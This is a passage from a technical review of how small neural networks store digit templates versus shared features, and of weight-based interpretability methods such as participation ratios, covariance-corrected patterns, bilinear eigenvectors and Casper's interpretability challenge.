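The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each network had 2,000 memories, initialized randomly and trained by back-propagation. At n = 2 and n = 3, the trained memories don't look like digits. At n = 20, many look like digits, with margins of near-zero weights around the strokes, where the thickness of handwriting varies. At n = 30, most memories show a whole digit or a large part of one, and a few still look like features.

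Judging pictures by eye is subjective, and impossible when the inputs aren't images, so Krotov and Hopfield devised two statistics that don't require a picture. One is the number of classes each memory supports. By the end of training, most outgoing weights are close to +1 or −1, and a memory supports the classes to which its weight is close to +1. At small n, most memories support three to five digits. At n = 30, more than 40% support only one.

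The second result is much more informative. If the ten outgoing weights had random signs, 57% of memories would vote for three to five classes and only 1% for exactly one. Labels with no structure would therefore typically give three to five votes, whereas having 40% of memories vote for a single class has to come from training. The vote count uses only the weights and directly measures how many classes share a unit.

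The other statistic counts how many memories, or units, work together in a decision. For each test image, Krotov and Hopfield found the memory with the largest contribution and counted the others that contributed more than 90% as much. At small n, many images had many such memories. At n = 30, more than 8,000 of the 10,000 test images had none. Computing this count requires test images as well as the weights.

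This count also depends on n for a reason unrelated to learning. To reach 90% of the largest contribution, a memory needs a match score of about 90% of the best one at n = 2, but about 99.6% at n = 30, so the count would fall even if training had produced identical memories in both networks. The count correctly describes how the network reaches its decisions, but only the vote count and the pictures are evidence that the stored patterns changed too.

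Test accuracy changed little as the networks shifted from features to templates. The networks with n = 2 misclassified about 1.6% of test images, which matched the best published results for comparable networks, and every network with n = 3 did slightly better. Performance was still competitive at n = 20, when many memories had become recognisable digits.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Krotov and Hopfield tuned other settings separately for each n. In particular, networks with n = 20 or 30 worked better with an error measure that put far more emphasis on the worst mistakes. Some of the difference between the memories could come from these settings.

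### Writing each memory as a mixture of training images

Boukacem, Leary and colleagues (2023), in *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks*, studied the same kind of network on a smaller scale, with 100 memories and 200 training digits, 20 from each class. They varied the power in the activation function, which is one less than Krotov and Hopfield's n, and the temperature, which divides the match score before the network raises it to that power. They rescaled the temperature so that 1 equals the score of a purely black-and-white image matched with itself. Scores below the temperature shrink when raised to a high power, so a higher temperature restricts strong responses to closer matches.

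Training changes a hidden unit's incoming weights by adding and subtracting multiples of the training images. A trained memory M can therefore be written as a weighted sum of them:

M = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α₂₀₀x₂₀₀

Boukacem and colleagues found the coefficients α with the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which gives the combination of images closest to the memory. If several combinations are equally close, it returns the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. A copy of one training image would have a coefficient of 1 for that image and 0 for all others, while a prototype would have positive coefficients for several images of the same class. A pattern that many classes share would have coefficients spread over images of several digits.

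At an activation power of 3, the memories were mixtures of many digits, with small positive and negative coefficients. Similar digits, such as 4, 7 and 9, often had large coefficients in the same memory, so the mixtures weren't random. As the power and the temperature rose, fewer images contributed. At the highest settings, a few images of one digit made up nearly all of each memory, and only that digit's label was positive. These memories are closer to copied examples than to blended prototypes, as expected when a network has one memory for every two training images.

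The decomposition also shows that a "feature" in these networks is a mixture of many whole digits, spread over the whole area where digits appear. It is shared between classes and works together with other memories, but it doesn't detect a part such as a loop or a stroke. Increasing the power changed how much the classes shared units and how many units worked together, but each unit's weights still covered a large area.

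How much more template-like the network becomes as the power rises depends on the temperature. At temperatures of 0.57 and 0.83, the number of images needed to rebuild a memory fell steadily as the power rose. Close to a temperature of 1, it stalled at 50 to 100 images for intermediate powers. In another series, with the activation power at 25, classes disappeared from the memories as the temperature rose above about 0.85. The digits 0 and 2 disappeared first, and above a temperature of 1 only the digit 1 remained.

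The method becomes ambiguous when some training images are combinations of others. For example, the four training images might be the T from the small grid, the T with an extra pixel at its foot, the T with an extra pixel at the left end of its bar, and the T with both extras. The last image equals the second plus the third minus the first, so a memory that copies it exactly could be described as one image or as a mixture of the other three. The pseudoinverse instead gives coefficients of −¼, ¼, ¼ and ¾, which make the exact copy look like a blend of all four.

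When there are more training images than pixels, many different mixtures of those images describe the same memory equally well. For MNIST, this is certain above 784 images, and it can happen with fewer because pixels that are blank in every image don't help to distinguish the images. Boukacem and colleagues avoided the problem by using only 200 digits, but it would arise for a network trained on all 60,000.

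### How templates form during training

Boukacem and colleagues also followed the memories through training. At an activation power of 30 and a temperature of 0.85, all 100 memories first came to resemble a 1. They then drifted together towards a mixture of digits and split into two groups. One group returned to resembling a 1, while the other became a mixture of 4, 7 and 9 and later split again. Memories that ended as 3s and memories that ended as 5s were identical until about epoch 1,800 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The splits happened in a similar order from run to run. At a power of 3 the memories did not split in this way, and the network began to recognise some examples of almost every digit at about the same time, around epoch 370.

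At epoch 1,250, the high-power network still contained mixtures of several digits, although it would end training with single-digit templates. A decomposition at that point would have suggested shared features, so inspecting a network before it has finished training can mislead.

*Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory* (Thériault and Tantari, 2025) gives a mathematical explanation for the splitting. It studies a related network in which at most one hidden unit can be active at a time, so each unit stands for one cluster of images. Suppose this network is at a stationary point, where the gradient of the error is zero. If some of its memories are duplicated, and each original splits its share of the data equally with its copy, the wider network is also at a stationary point. The paper proves that when the network responds steeply enough to close matches, this new point is a saddle, so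 moving the duplicates apart in some direction reduces the error. Identical memories therefore tend to separate. Thériault and Tantari used this result to train a small network first and then enlarge it by splitting its memories, which considerably reduced the computation needed for training.

They control steepness with β, the inverse of a temperature. With 1,000 memories, accuracy on MNIST rose from 79% at β = 6 to 91% at β = 18. Low values gave blurred memories with little variety, and high values left many memories stuck as noise. A method that increased β slowly during training gave the best accuracy, 96%. Accuracy therefore depends on the quality of the templates, although in Krotov and Hopfield's experiments it barely changed when the network switched from shared features to templates.

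Thériault and Tantari also compared the trained network with an explicit template matcher. For each test digit, they found the most similar memory and assigned the digit that memory's most likely label. This label matched the network's answer on about 98% of test digits. Any two accurate classifiers will agree on most images, so the digits that the network got wrong are a stricter test. On those, the two methods agreed about 70% of the time, which is hard to explain unless the nearest memory usually determines the network's answer. This is expected, because the design allows only one active hidden unit. The same comparison could be run on a network whose strategy is unknown.

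Thériault (2026), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, found that increasing the amount of data can produce a similar progression from coarse to fine. In the paper's calculations, one network learns from examples that another network generates from a set of correlated patterns. As the number of examples grows, the learner passes through several regimes and represents the patterns in increasing detail.

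### When the training data decide

Templates can also form without a steep activation function. In *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability*, McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2025) used standard Hopfield networks, in which n stays at 2. They made 100 noisy copies of each of 20 random patterns, with a noise level p of 0.2. A network of 256 units can reliably store only about 35 unrelated patterns, so it couldn't hold all 2,000 copies. It could still have stable states at the 20 original patterns, which were not in its training data, because the features shared by each pattern's copies add up in the connections while the noise largely cancels.

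The strength of such a prototype is proportional to the number of copies times (1 − 2p)², so one hundred copies at this noise level reinforce the original as much as 36 clean presentations would. McAlister and colleagues describe the mechanism as very different from the switch in dense associative memory. The prototype is also in a different place. It is a stable state of the whole network, spread over the connections between units, so no hidden unit has weights that look like it and counting votes per unit would miss it.

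In a toy model from the AI company Anthropic, the size of the training set determines what the network represents. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, didn't use images. Each input was a list of 10,000 numbers, called features, and each feature was zero with probability 0.999. An input therefore had about ten nonzero features, and two inputs rarely had any in common. The network compressed the list x into just two numbers and tried to reconstruct it:

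h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Wᵀ is the weight table W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of biases. Two numbers can't preserve 10,000 features, so most of the information is lost.

With few training examples, the network stored whole inputs. The compressed examples lay at equal angles around a circle, while the directions that the weight matrix W assigned to individual features looked disordered. With many examples, the network learned components that many inputs share. It placed five features at the corners of a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995.

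Henighan and colleagues measured this by calculating how much of the compressed space each training example has to itself:

Dᵢ = |hᵢ|² / Σⱼ(ĥᵢ·hⱼ)²

Here hᵢ is the compressed version of example i, ĥᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all examples, including i. If T examples form a regular polygon, each has D = 2/T. The same formula works for features with the columns of W in place of the example vectors, so a researcher can compare the two accounts on one scale. In small training sets, the values for examples followed 2/T, while those for features were close to zero. In large sets, the five features in the pentagon had high values. This measurement needs the training examples, so it can't be used when only the weights are available.

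Two outside researchers repeated the experiment. Adam Jermyn found the same progression, but in his networks the shared features appeared at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn found the effect with a tenth as many features, with different error measures, and with a ReLU between the layers. Jermyn then varied how often each feature occurred. The networks learned shared features once each feature had occurred roughly ten times in the training set, and changing the penalty on large weights didn't affect this threshold. The pattern was less clear in networks with a larger compressed space.

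He also showed that one network can both learn shared features and store a single example. When he repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, the network stored it alongside four shared features, in the position a fifth feature would normally occupy.

For training sets of intermediate size, Henighan and colleagues couldn't tell what their network had learned. A later note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* traced the confusion to poor optimisation. With a better learning rate, storing examples gave the lowest training error up to about 500,000 examples, far beyond the point at which the original networks had switched to features. The strategy a network learns therefore depends on how well it is optimised as well as on the data. From about 1,000 examples upwards, the best solutions gradually shifted from storing single examples to storing clusters of similar ones, much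 like prototypes.

### Boltzmann machines that build digits from strokes

Restricted Boltzmann machines produce recognisable parts of objects, which none of the feature regimes so far did. They have a visible layer for the image and a hidden layer, with connections only between the two. They learn without labels, by adjusting their weights until the images they generate resemble the training images.

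In *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Tubiana and Monasson (2016) trained a restricted Boltzmann machine with 400 hidden ReLUs on MNIST. Each hidden unit developed strong weights in only a small area of the image, shaped like a short pen stroke. The machine generated each digit by combining these strokes. For a typical digit, about 240 hidden units were silent and about 20 were strongly active. Many of the generated digits closely matched test images that the machine had not been trained on.

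To count the strongly active units, they used a participation ratio:

L = (Σh³)² / Σh⁶

where h is the activity of each hidden unit. If k units are equally active and the others are silent, L is exactly k. Cubing the activities keeps a large number of weakly active units from inflating the count. It plays the same role as Krotov and Hopfield's count of contributors, without an arbitrary cutoff at 0.9.

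Tubiana and Monasson then calculated how machines with random weights behave. They found three phases, or regimes with sharp boundaries between them, like ice and water. In one, a single hidden unit's pattern dominates the whole image, as a template would. In another, the spin-glass phase, all the hidden units are weakly active and no pattern is visible. In the third, the compositional phase, many units are strongly active together, and each supplies a part of the image.

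The compositional phase requires most weights to be close to zero, hidden units with thresholds high enough that small accidental matches don't activate them, and suitable biases on the pixels. The theory predicts that the number of active units rises in inverse proportion to the fraction of nonzero weights. In the trained machine, that fraction was about 0.1, so with 20 active strokes, each pixel lies under about two of them on average. Tubiana and Monasson trained more machines with different penalties on the weights, and the number of active units followed the predicted curve.

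Strokes also allow a digit to change gradually, since replacing a few active units alters it only slightly. A series of these replacements can turn it into another digit through well-drawn but ambiguous shapes. A standard Hopfield network has to jump from one stored pattern to another. However, the Boltzmann machines are less useful than dense associative memory as evidence about templates, because the phase with one dominant pattern comes from calculations with random weights, and the machines trained on digits were all in the compositional phase.

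The activation function matters here too. di Sarra and Roudi (2026), in *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, rewrote the machine as a set of direct interactions between pixels. An interaction of order s changes an image's probability only when s particular pixels are all on. An interaction among all five pixels of a T would thus behave much like a T template. Linear hidden units produce interactions between pairs at most. With an exponential activation function and random weights w, each additional pixel multiplies the average strength of the interaction by

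γ = ⟨eʷ⟩ − 1

where the angle brackets denote an average over the weights. If γ is greater than 1, interactions among many pixels are stronger than interactions among few. With ReLU or step functions, strong interactions among many pixels are rare. This agrees with the effect of a high power in dense associative memory, although it concerns the statistics of random weights, and training could still find the rare cases.

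### How much carries over to ordinary networks

Under the equivalence between dense associative memory and a network with one hidden layer, common activation functions have low values of n, with ReLU at n = 2 and the older S-shaped functions at n = 1. An ordinary ReLU classifier for digits should therefore tend towards shared patterns. Krotov and Hopfield's ReLU network had 2,000 hidden units for ten classes, enough for 200 templates per digit, but it didn't store recognisable digits. Room for templates is evidently not enough to produce them, even when objects stay in one pose.

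That expectation is tentative because their training was unusual in keeping all weights between −1 and 1 and in its error measure. They also tried the softmax outputs and cross-entropy error that most classifiers use, but report only that the results were worse. Without the limit on the weights, outgoing weights don't gather at +1 and −1, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff for counting votes.

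A network that stores templates can still have a long list of contributors if its activation function isn't steep. Suppose a ReLU network stored 200 templates for the digit 7. A new 7 would match many of them almost equally well, and all of those would pass the 90% mark. To tell templates from shared features, one would also have to check whether the contributors all support the same single class, as templates would, or each support several classes.

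For deep networks the evidence is only suggestive. Boukacem and colleagues cite a study of transformers, the architecture behind large language models, in which early layers responded to many stored patterns at once and some later layers to very few. They propose that the shift from features to prototypes may occur across the layers of a single network. But a transformer's stored patterns aren't pictures of objects, and a late layer that responds to one pattern may be matching a combination of features that earlier layers have already detected.

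All the image experiments also used MNIST, whose digits are centred and roughly upright. The experiments show that the activation function and the training procedure can change a network's strategy when the pose hardly varies. We can't tell from them whether varied positions and orientations would push the same networks towards shared features.

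## Reading the strategy from the weights of small image classifiers

A unit in the first layer has one weight for every pixel it receives, so anyone can draw its weights as a picture, with one colour for positive weights and another for negative ones. A template for the digit 3 should look like a 3. Dense associative memories with a high power produce such pictures. Ordinary classifiers produce pictures that are much harder to read, and even a clear picture can be misleading.

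### Weights drawn as pictures

Weights are easiest to interpret in a digit classifier with no hidden layer. Plotted as images, the weights of its ten output units usually look like blurred digits, with positive weights where the digit tends to have ink and negative weights where ink would suggest another digit. The image for 0, for example, is a ring with a strongly negative centre. The architecture allows only one pattern per class, so template matching is the only strategy available, but the images do show what templates look like after training.

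Even here, different pictures can produce the same decisions. The classifier chooses the digit with the highest score, and adding the same picture to all ten sets of weights would change every score by the same amount. Only the differences between the pictures affect the decisions, so it makes sense to subtract the average of the ten from each before judging what they look like.

Weights in hidden layers are harder to interpret. *Analyzing our neural network*, from the mathematics education site 3Blue1Brown, examines a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 16 units each that classifies about 96% of new digits correctly. The site's introductory lesson had suggested that the first hidden layer might detect little edges and the second might combine them into loops and strokes. But the first layer's trained weights looked "almost random", with some loose blobs in the middle, and resembled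 neither edges nor digits.

Some of the apparent randomness in pictures of first-layer weights can come from pixels near the border that are blank in every training image. Back-propagation changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the value of its pixel, so the weights from these pixels keep their random starting values unless the training procedure also shrinks all weights. These weights have no effect on ordinary digits, so measurements of the pictures should leave them out.

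3Blue1Brown also gave the network an image of random noise, which it confidently classified as a 5. This is a weakness, but it isn't evidence against template matching, because a template matcher with no threshold for rejecting poor matches would also classify noise as a digit.

Convolutional networks have smaller filters, but these aren't always easier to interpret. *Topological Deep Learning* (2021) shows the first-layer filters of a network that reached about 99% on MNIST. Some look like edge detectors, and others have idiosyncratic patterns with no obvious use. The network in *From Compass and Ruler to Convolution and Nonlinearity* (Dagès and colleagues, 2023) estimated a radius using just one filter and one fully connected layer. The filter looked roughly like a derivative, which responds to changes in brightness, but explaining the rest of the weights took a separate mathematical analysis.

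Recognisable filters don't reveal the network's strategy either, because later layers may use them in unexpected ways. *The Internal State of a CNN-like Classifier* used hand-set corner templates as filters, but the first rule learned from their outputs separated triangles from squares by whether the middle of the image was empty.

### Measuring resemblance and coverage

Instead of judging the weights by eye, we can measure the cosine similarity (the cos θ from the geometry of the weighted sum) between a unit's weights and either the average image of a class or a single training image. Weights that store a prototype should match the class average best, while weights that copy a training example should match that one image best. With 60,000 training images, even meaningless weights will match at least one fairly well, so the comparison needs a baseline, such as the best match for the same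 network's weights before training.

The other measurement is a participation ratio like the one Tubiana and Monasson used to count active units. Here it estimates how many pixels a unit's weights cover:

P = (Σw²)² / Σw⁴

P again equals k when there are k equal nonzero weights, and it is less than the number of nonzero weights when they are unequal. For example, the T template averaged over four orientations has a weight of 1 in the centre and ½ on the eight surrounding pixels. Σw² is therefore 3 and Σw⁴ is 1.5, so P is 6, although nine weights are nonzero.

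The small grid shows how the two measurements can disagree. The table gives both for three sets of weights. The second column compares the weights with the T, and the third compares them with the T minus the average of the T and the L.

| Weights | Cosine with the T | Cosine with the T minus the average image | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| T template | 1.00 | 0.55 | 5 |
| T minus L | 0.55 | 1.00 | 6 |
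| Either bar detector | 0.77 | 0.47 | 3 |

The T minus the L is the best set of weights for telling these two letters apart in white noise, and it covers both letters, but its first cosine with the T is lower than a bar detector's. With the average image subtracted, its cosine is well above the bar detector's. This correction also matters for digits, which resemble one another because they all have ink in the middle of the image. But it also makes the plain T template score barely higher than a bar detector, so both cosines are worth reporting.

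Participation ratios also need a baseline. Random weights drawn from a normal distribution have a P of about a third of the number of pixels, or 261 for a 28-by-28 image. That is more than the area of ink in a typical handwritten digit, so a high ratio may mean either that the unit holds a template or that it has learned very little. The measure also ignores where the weights are, so five scattered pixels score the same as a five-pixel T. It is most useful together with a cosine, because a whole-object template should both cover about as many pixels as the object and resemble it.

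### Large weights where there is no signal

The main objection to reading weights this way comes from brain imaging, where researchers often train a linear classifier on recordings and treat its weights as a map of the brain activity involved in a task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that such maps can highlight places with no relevant activity, and warned that a surgeon relying on one could cut in the wrong place.

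Their simplest example translates directly to two pixels. Pixel 1 contains a signal s plus some noise d, and pixel 2 contains only the same noise:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

The best weights are (1, −1), because subtracting the second pixel from the first removes the noise and leaves s. Both weights have the same magnitude even though the second pixel contains no signal, so a picture of them would suggest that the object covers both pixels.

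A pixel with no signal can even have a larger weight than one with signal. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes have different averages in the first measurement and identical averages in the second, and the noise in the two measurements is strongly correlated. The best classifier gives the second measurement twice the weight of the first. The second measurement alone has a correlation of only 0.04 with the class, but weighting it this way raises the correlation from 0.83 for the first measurement alone to 0.92 for the classifier's output.

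The reverse error is also possible, because a pixel can belong to the object and have a weight of zero, as the two pixels shared by the T and the L do.

Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction. Instead of looking at the weight of each pixel, calculate how that pixel varies together with the unit's output ŝ:

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

In matrix form, the correction multiplies the weights by the pixels' covariance matrix. In the two-pixel example, the output is s. The first pixel varies with s and the second doesn't, so the corrected pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows the signal only in the first pixel. The correction also recovers the object's pattern, up to an overall scale, from a matched filter for correlated noise.

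Computing the corrected pattern requires the weights and images similar to those the network normally receives. The weights are proportional to this pattern only if the pixels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This is rarely true, because neighbouring pixels in photographs and handwriting are strongly correlated.

The correction has a serious drawback for identifying a network's strategy, because it can make a part detector look like a template. Suppose half the training images show a T in a fixed position and the rest are blank. A horizontal-bar detector uses only three pixels, but all five pixels of the T brighten and darken together, so they all have the same covariance with the detector's output. The corrected pattern is therefore a complete T. Coverage should be measured from the raw weights, since they show which pixels the unit uses. The corrected pattern is better for working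 out which signal the unit picks up, because it shows the pattern in the data that goes with the unit's response.

Heatmaps, which colour each pixel by its importance to a decision, have the same problem. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that several common methods for producing heatmaps reduce to the weight vector when the model is linear. These heatmaps therefore also highlight pixels that only cancel noise.

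Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended the covariance correction to nonlinear networks. Their method, PatternLocal, approximates the network near one image with a linear model, then applies the correction using similar training images. They tested it on noisy images of T and L shapes, including a version with the shapes shifted and rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. They had made the images, so they knew which pixels belonged to each shape. PatternLocal consistently matched those pixels better than the other methods they compared. But it needs enough similar training images, and like the linear version, it describes a pattern in the data rather than the pixels a unit uses.

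### Bilinear layers

Hidden layers with ReLUs are hard to summarise because each unit switches off for some images, so a different set of weights is in use each time. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoided this by changing the architecture. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them:

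h = (w·x)(v·x)

where w and v are separate lists of weights. The output for a class is a weighted sum of these products. Multiplying everything out gives one term for every pair of pixels, so the whole calculation for that class fits in a single square table Q, called the interaction matrix. The entry in row i and column j gives the effect on the class score when pixels i and j are bright together.

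A table with one row and one column for each pixel is too big to read, but it has a convenient property. Since pixel i with pixel j is the same pair as pixel j with pixel i, the table can be made symmetric without changing any output. A theorem of linear algebra then splits it into separate patterns e₁, e₂ and so on, called eigenvectors, each with a number λ, its eigenvalue:

score = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

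Each eigenvector can be drawn as a picture. Its contribution to the class score is the square of its match with the image, multiplied by its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues therefore raise the score, negative ones lower it, and those near zero barely change it. This formula gives exactly the same output as the original layer.

The square is the same curve as the activation function of a dense associative memory at n = 3, except that it is also large for strong negative matches. An image gives a large response if it matches either the positive or the negative areas of an eigenvector, but if it matches both, the two contributions cancel. One eigenvector can therefore hold two different patterns, and its overall sign has no meaning.

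A hidden unit that detects parts and combines them can still have a main eigenvector that looks like a template of the whole object. Suppose a unit on the small grid multiplies the response of a horizontal-bar detector at the top of the T by that of a vertical-bar detector at its stem. Both responses are 3 for a T, so the unit's output is 9. For the horizontal bar alone, they are 3 and 1, so the output is 3. The unit's main eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 2, is a complete T with double weight where the bars meet. The only other eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, −1, has positive weights on the two ends of the horizontal bar and negative weights on the lower two pixels of the stem. It lowers the output when one bar is much stronger than the other.

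A second network could have one hidden unit with a T-shaped template and another with that corrective pattern. It would produce the same output as the first for every image, so neither the eigenvectors nor any behavioural test could distinguish the two. One has to look at the hidden units' own weights and check whether the network also uses the bar detectors for other letters.

Correlated noise causes trouble here as well. Gjølbye and colleagues give an example with three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The class depends on whether the signals s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so x₃ contains only noise. The best classifier uses the sign of

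(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃)

which is exactly what one bilinear unit can compute. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue in size is proportional to (1, −1, −2). Its biggest weight is on the input that contains no signal.

### Eigenvectors of digits and clothes

Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers with one bilinear layer on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small images of clothing. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), found that keeping only ten eigenvectors for each digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

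The MNIST eigenvectors included both strokes and whole digits. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two responded to the lower part. One of the main eigenvectors for 6 looked like the whole digit. Negative eigenvectors often responded to a stroke that would change the digit into another one, such as the line that would turn a 4 into a 9 by closing its top. On Fashion-MNIST, the main eigenvectors mostly detected edges at particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs.

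Whether the displayed eigenvectors look like whole digits or parts of digits depends partly on how they were chosen. In the earlier paper, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg ranked them by average response to the images and found that those for 0, 2, 3 and 6 resembled whole digits, while those for 4 and 5 emphasised parts. They noted that this ranking favours complete-looking pictures because these overlap more with the images. The later paper ranked them by eigenvalue, and the top-ranked eigenvector for 2 matched only the bottom of the digit.

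An eigenvector can also look right for one digit but respond more strongly to another. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found that the most important positive eigenvector for the digit 1 responded most strongly to 4s. The main negative eigenvector responded to horizontal lines across the middle, which 4s have and 1s usually don't, so it probably offset the positive eigenvector's response to 4s. Either eigenvector alone would give a poor account of how the network recognises a 1.

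The MNIST results on coverage are mixed. Several eigenvectors contribute to each digit, but they don't show whether classes share features, because the method calculates a separate set for each digit. Pearce and colleagues used a related decomposition to look for patterns across all ten digits. The strongest pattern separated digits with a prominent vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from digits with a prominent horizontal line, especially 5. The next separated digits by the direction of the stroke at the top. These two patterns affect many classes at once, so they are better evidence for shared features than the stroke-like pictures for single digits, though some of the weaker patterns depended mainly on one digit.

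The top eigenvectors were also similar across networks of the same size trained from different random starting weights, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. This makes it unlikely that the pictures are accidents of one training run, but it doesn't distinguish templates from shared strokes, because a network could learn either with equal consistency.

To check that the patterns affect the network's decisions, Pearce and colleagues used them to build faint masks from the weights alone, then added the masks to the test images. Masks designed to activate the main eigenvectors for 3 reduced accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and made the network mistake more digits for 3s. The mask they display doesn't look like a 3, although the eigenvector behind it does. They designed the mask to activate that eigenvector without activating nine others, and the overlap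 between the eigenvectors' patterns changed the mask's shape.

A second bilinear layer makes the pictures harder to use. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found that, in a two-layer network, the patterns that raised a digit's score included sharp lines specific to that digit, while those that lowered it included vague versions of the same digit. They suggested, but didn't test, that the vague patterns reject lookalikes. Under this explanation, a shape that only roughly resembles a 6 would activate the vague pattern without fully activating the sharp lines. Each additional layer also multiplies the number of first-layer patterns, so the method soon produces too many pictures to inspect.

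### Why noise makes the pictures clearer

Many of the clean pictures depend on how Pearce and colleagues trained the networks. Without measures against overfitting, the eigenvectors had large weights on rarely lit pixels near the edge of the image. Adding random noise to the training images removed most of these large weights, and more noise made the eigenvectors look more like digits.

The two-pixel example suggests why. Suppose the shared noise d has variance D, and training adds independent noise of variance v to each pixel. The best weights change from (1, −1) to

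(1, −D/(D + v))

The second weight is −½ when v equals D, but only −0.1 when v is nine times D. As v grows, the second pixel adds more noise of its own and becomes less useful for cancelling noise, so the weights move closer to the pattern of the signal. With enough independent noise, the best linear weights approach the difference between the average images of the two classes, which is the matched filter for white noise.

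Training with noise may therefore make a network more like a template matcher and its weights easier to interpret. If so, the digit-like pictures show how networks trained with noise work, and a network trained on clean images might work differently. This calculation is for a linear classifier, so applying it to a bilinear layer is only an analogy, but it fits the pictures.

The change can't be detected from accuracy. In Pearce and colleagues' earlier paper, adding noise to the inputs of every layer raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Also adding weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training, made the pictures even cleaner but brought accuracy back to about 98.05%.

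Measuring coverage alone could also give the wrong idea about the effect of noise. Pearce and colleagues estimated the number of pixels in an eigenvector with (Σ|w|)²/Σw², which, like the participation ratio, equals k when k weights have the same size and the rest are zero. They found that noise concentrated the eigenvectors on fewer pixels. Much of this reduction could come from removing scattered weights around the digit, so the lower number alone doesn't show that the network moved from whole digits to parts. The paper's main text reports fewer important eigenvectors with more noise, but an appendix reports more of them.

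Shifting the training digits by up to seven pixels in each direction produced several eigenvectors with similar patterns in different places, much as the theory predicts for a network without convolution. Blurring the training images made the eigenvectors smoother but otherwise hardly changed them.

### A network with a planted template

These methods would be easier to trust if they had been tested on a network whose strategy was fixed in advance and hidden from the people studying it. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set up something close to this in February 2023. He invented a secret rule that divided MNIST images into two groups, trained a small convolutional network to apply it, and challenged others to recover the rule from the network. The network reached 95.58% accuracy on test images. Casper also gave a few hints, including a picture of a handwritten 1.

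Casper later revealed in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that this picture was the target of the rule. The rule used the L1 distance between an image and the target, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. An image belonged to group 1 if this distance was small or large, and to group 0 if it was in between.

This is template matching by design, because the distance is almost a weighted sum. If every pixel of the target t is 0 or 1 and every pixel of the image x lies between them, then

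L1 distance = (number of lit pixels in t) − 2 x·(t − ½)

The weights are +½ on the target's lit pixels and −½ everywhere else. For example, if the target is the five-pixel T, a plus in the middle of the grid shares three lit pixels with it and has two outside it. The weighted sum is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the distance is 5 − 2 × 0.5 = 4, which is the number of pixels that differ. Casper's target had some grey pixels at the edges of its stroke, so the formula is only approximate for that target.

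Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge. They began with the last hidden layer, which has 200 units, and plotted its activity in two dimensions for many images. The points formed a V, with group 0 images at the corner and group 1 images along the two arms. For each unit, they then generated an image that activated it strongly. Many of these images looked like a 1, and many others like a photographic negative of a 1.

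When they added Casper's hint image to the plot, it was at the far end of one arm. Its negative, made by subtracting every pixel value from 1, lined up with the other arm. By trial and error, they found a rule that multiplies each pixel of the image by the target's value at that pixel minus one half, then adds up the results. The rule assigns the image to group 0 if the total lies between two cutoffs. The same weighted sum appears in the formula for L1 distance. Their rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images.

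They identified 48 units that responded to the 1, 31 that responded to its negative, and 121 that did nothing useful. The second group is probably less specific than its name suggests, because an image matches the negative of a 1 when it has a lot of ink away from the 1's stroke, as many large, round digits do. The image farthest along that arm was a 0.

To test this account, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first ablated units by setting their activity to zero. This unexpectedly pushed almost every image into group 1, because the units for the negative 1 normally had a value below zero when they detected nothing. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then replaced each unit's activity with its lowest value over the whole dataset instead. The damage was now selective, as one would expect from ablating templates. For images similar to the target, ablating the 48 units reduced the network to chance, while ablating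 the 31 had little effect. For images similar to the negative, the effects were reversed.

A stricter test, called causal scrubbing, replaces each unit's activity with its activity on a different image that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. Units that supposedly did nothing received values from random images. A unit that should be inactive received its value from another image where it should also be inactive, and a unit that should be active received its value from an image with a nearly identical similarity score. When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn made all the replacements at once, 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same, so their explanation accounts for most of the network's behaviour.

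Casper called the solution a clear win for this kind of analysis, but he regretted giving the hint image because someone else found the rule by experimenting with the network without looking inside it. He was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint. Because they had it, however, their work is stronger evidence that researchers can confirm a template than that they can discover one. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also used the units' activity and the dataset, not only the weights.

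Pearce and colleagues returned to the problem to see whether the weights alone were enough to solve it. Their method doesn't work on Casper's network, which isn't bilinear, so they trained their own. They also describe the rule differently, as high cosine similarity to the target or its negative. The two rules are related but not identical. For example, a T at half brightness has a cosine similarity of 1 with the full-brightness T but an L1 distance of 2.5 from it.

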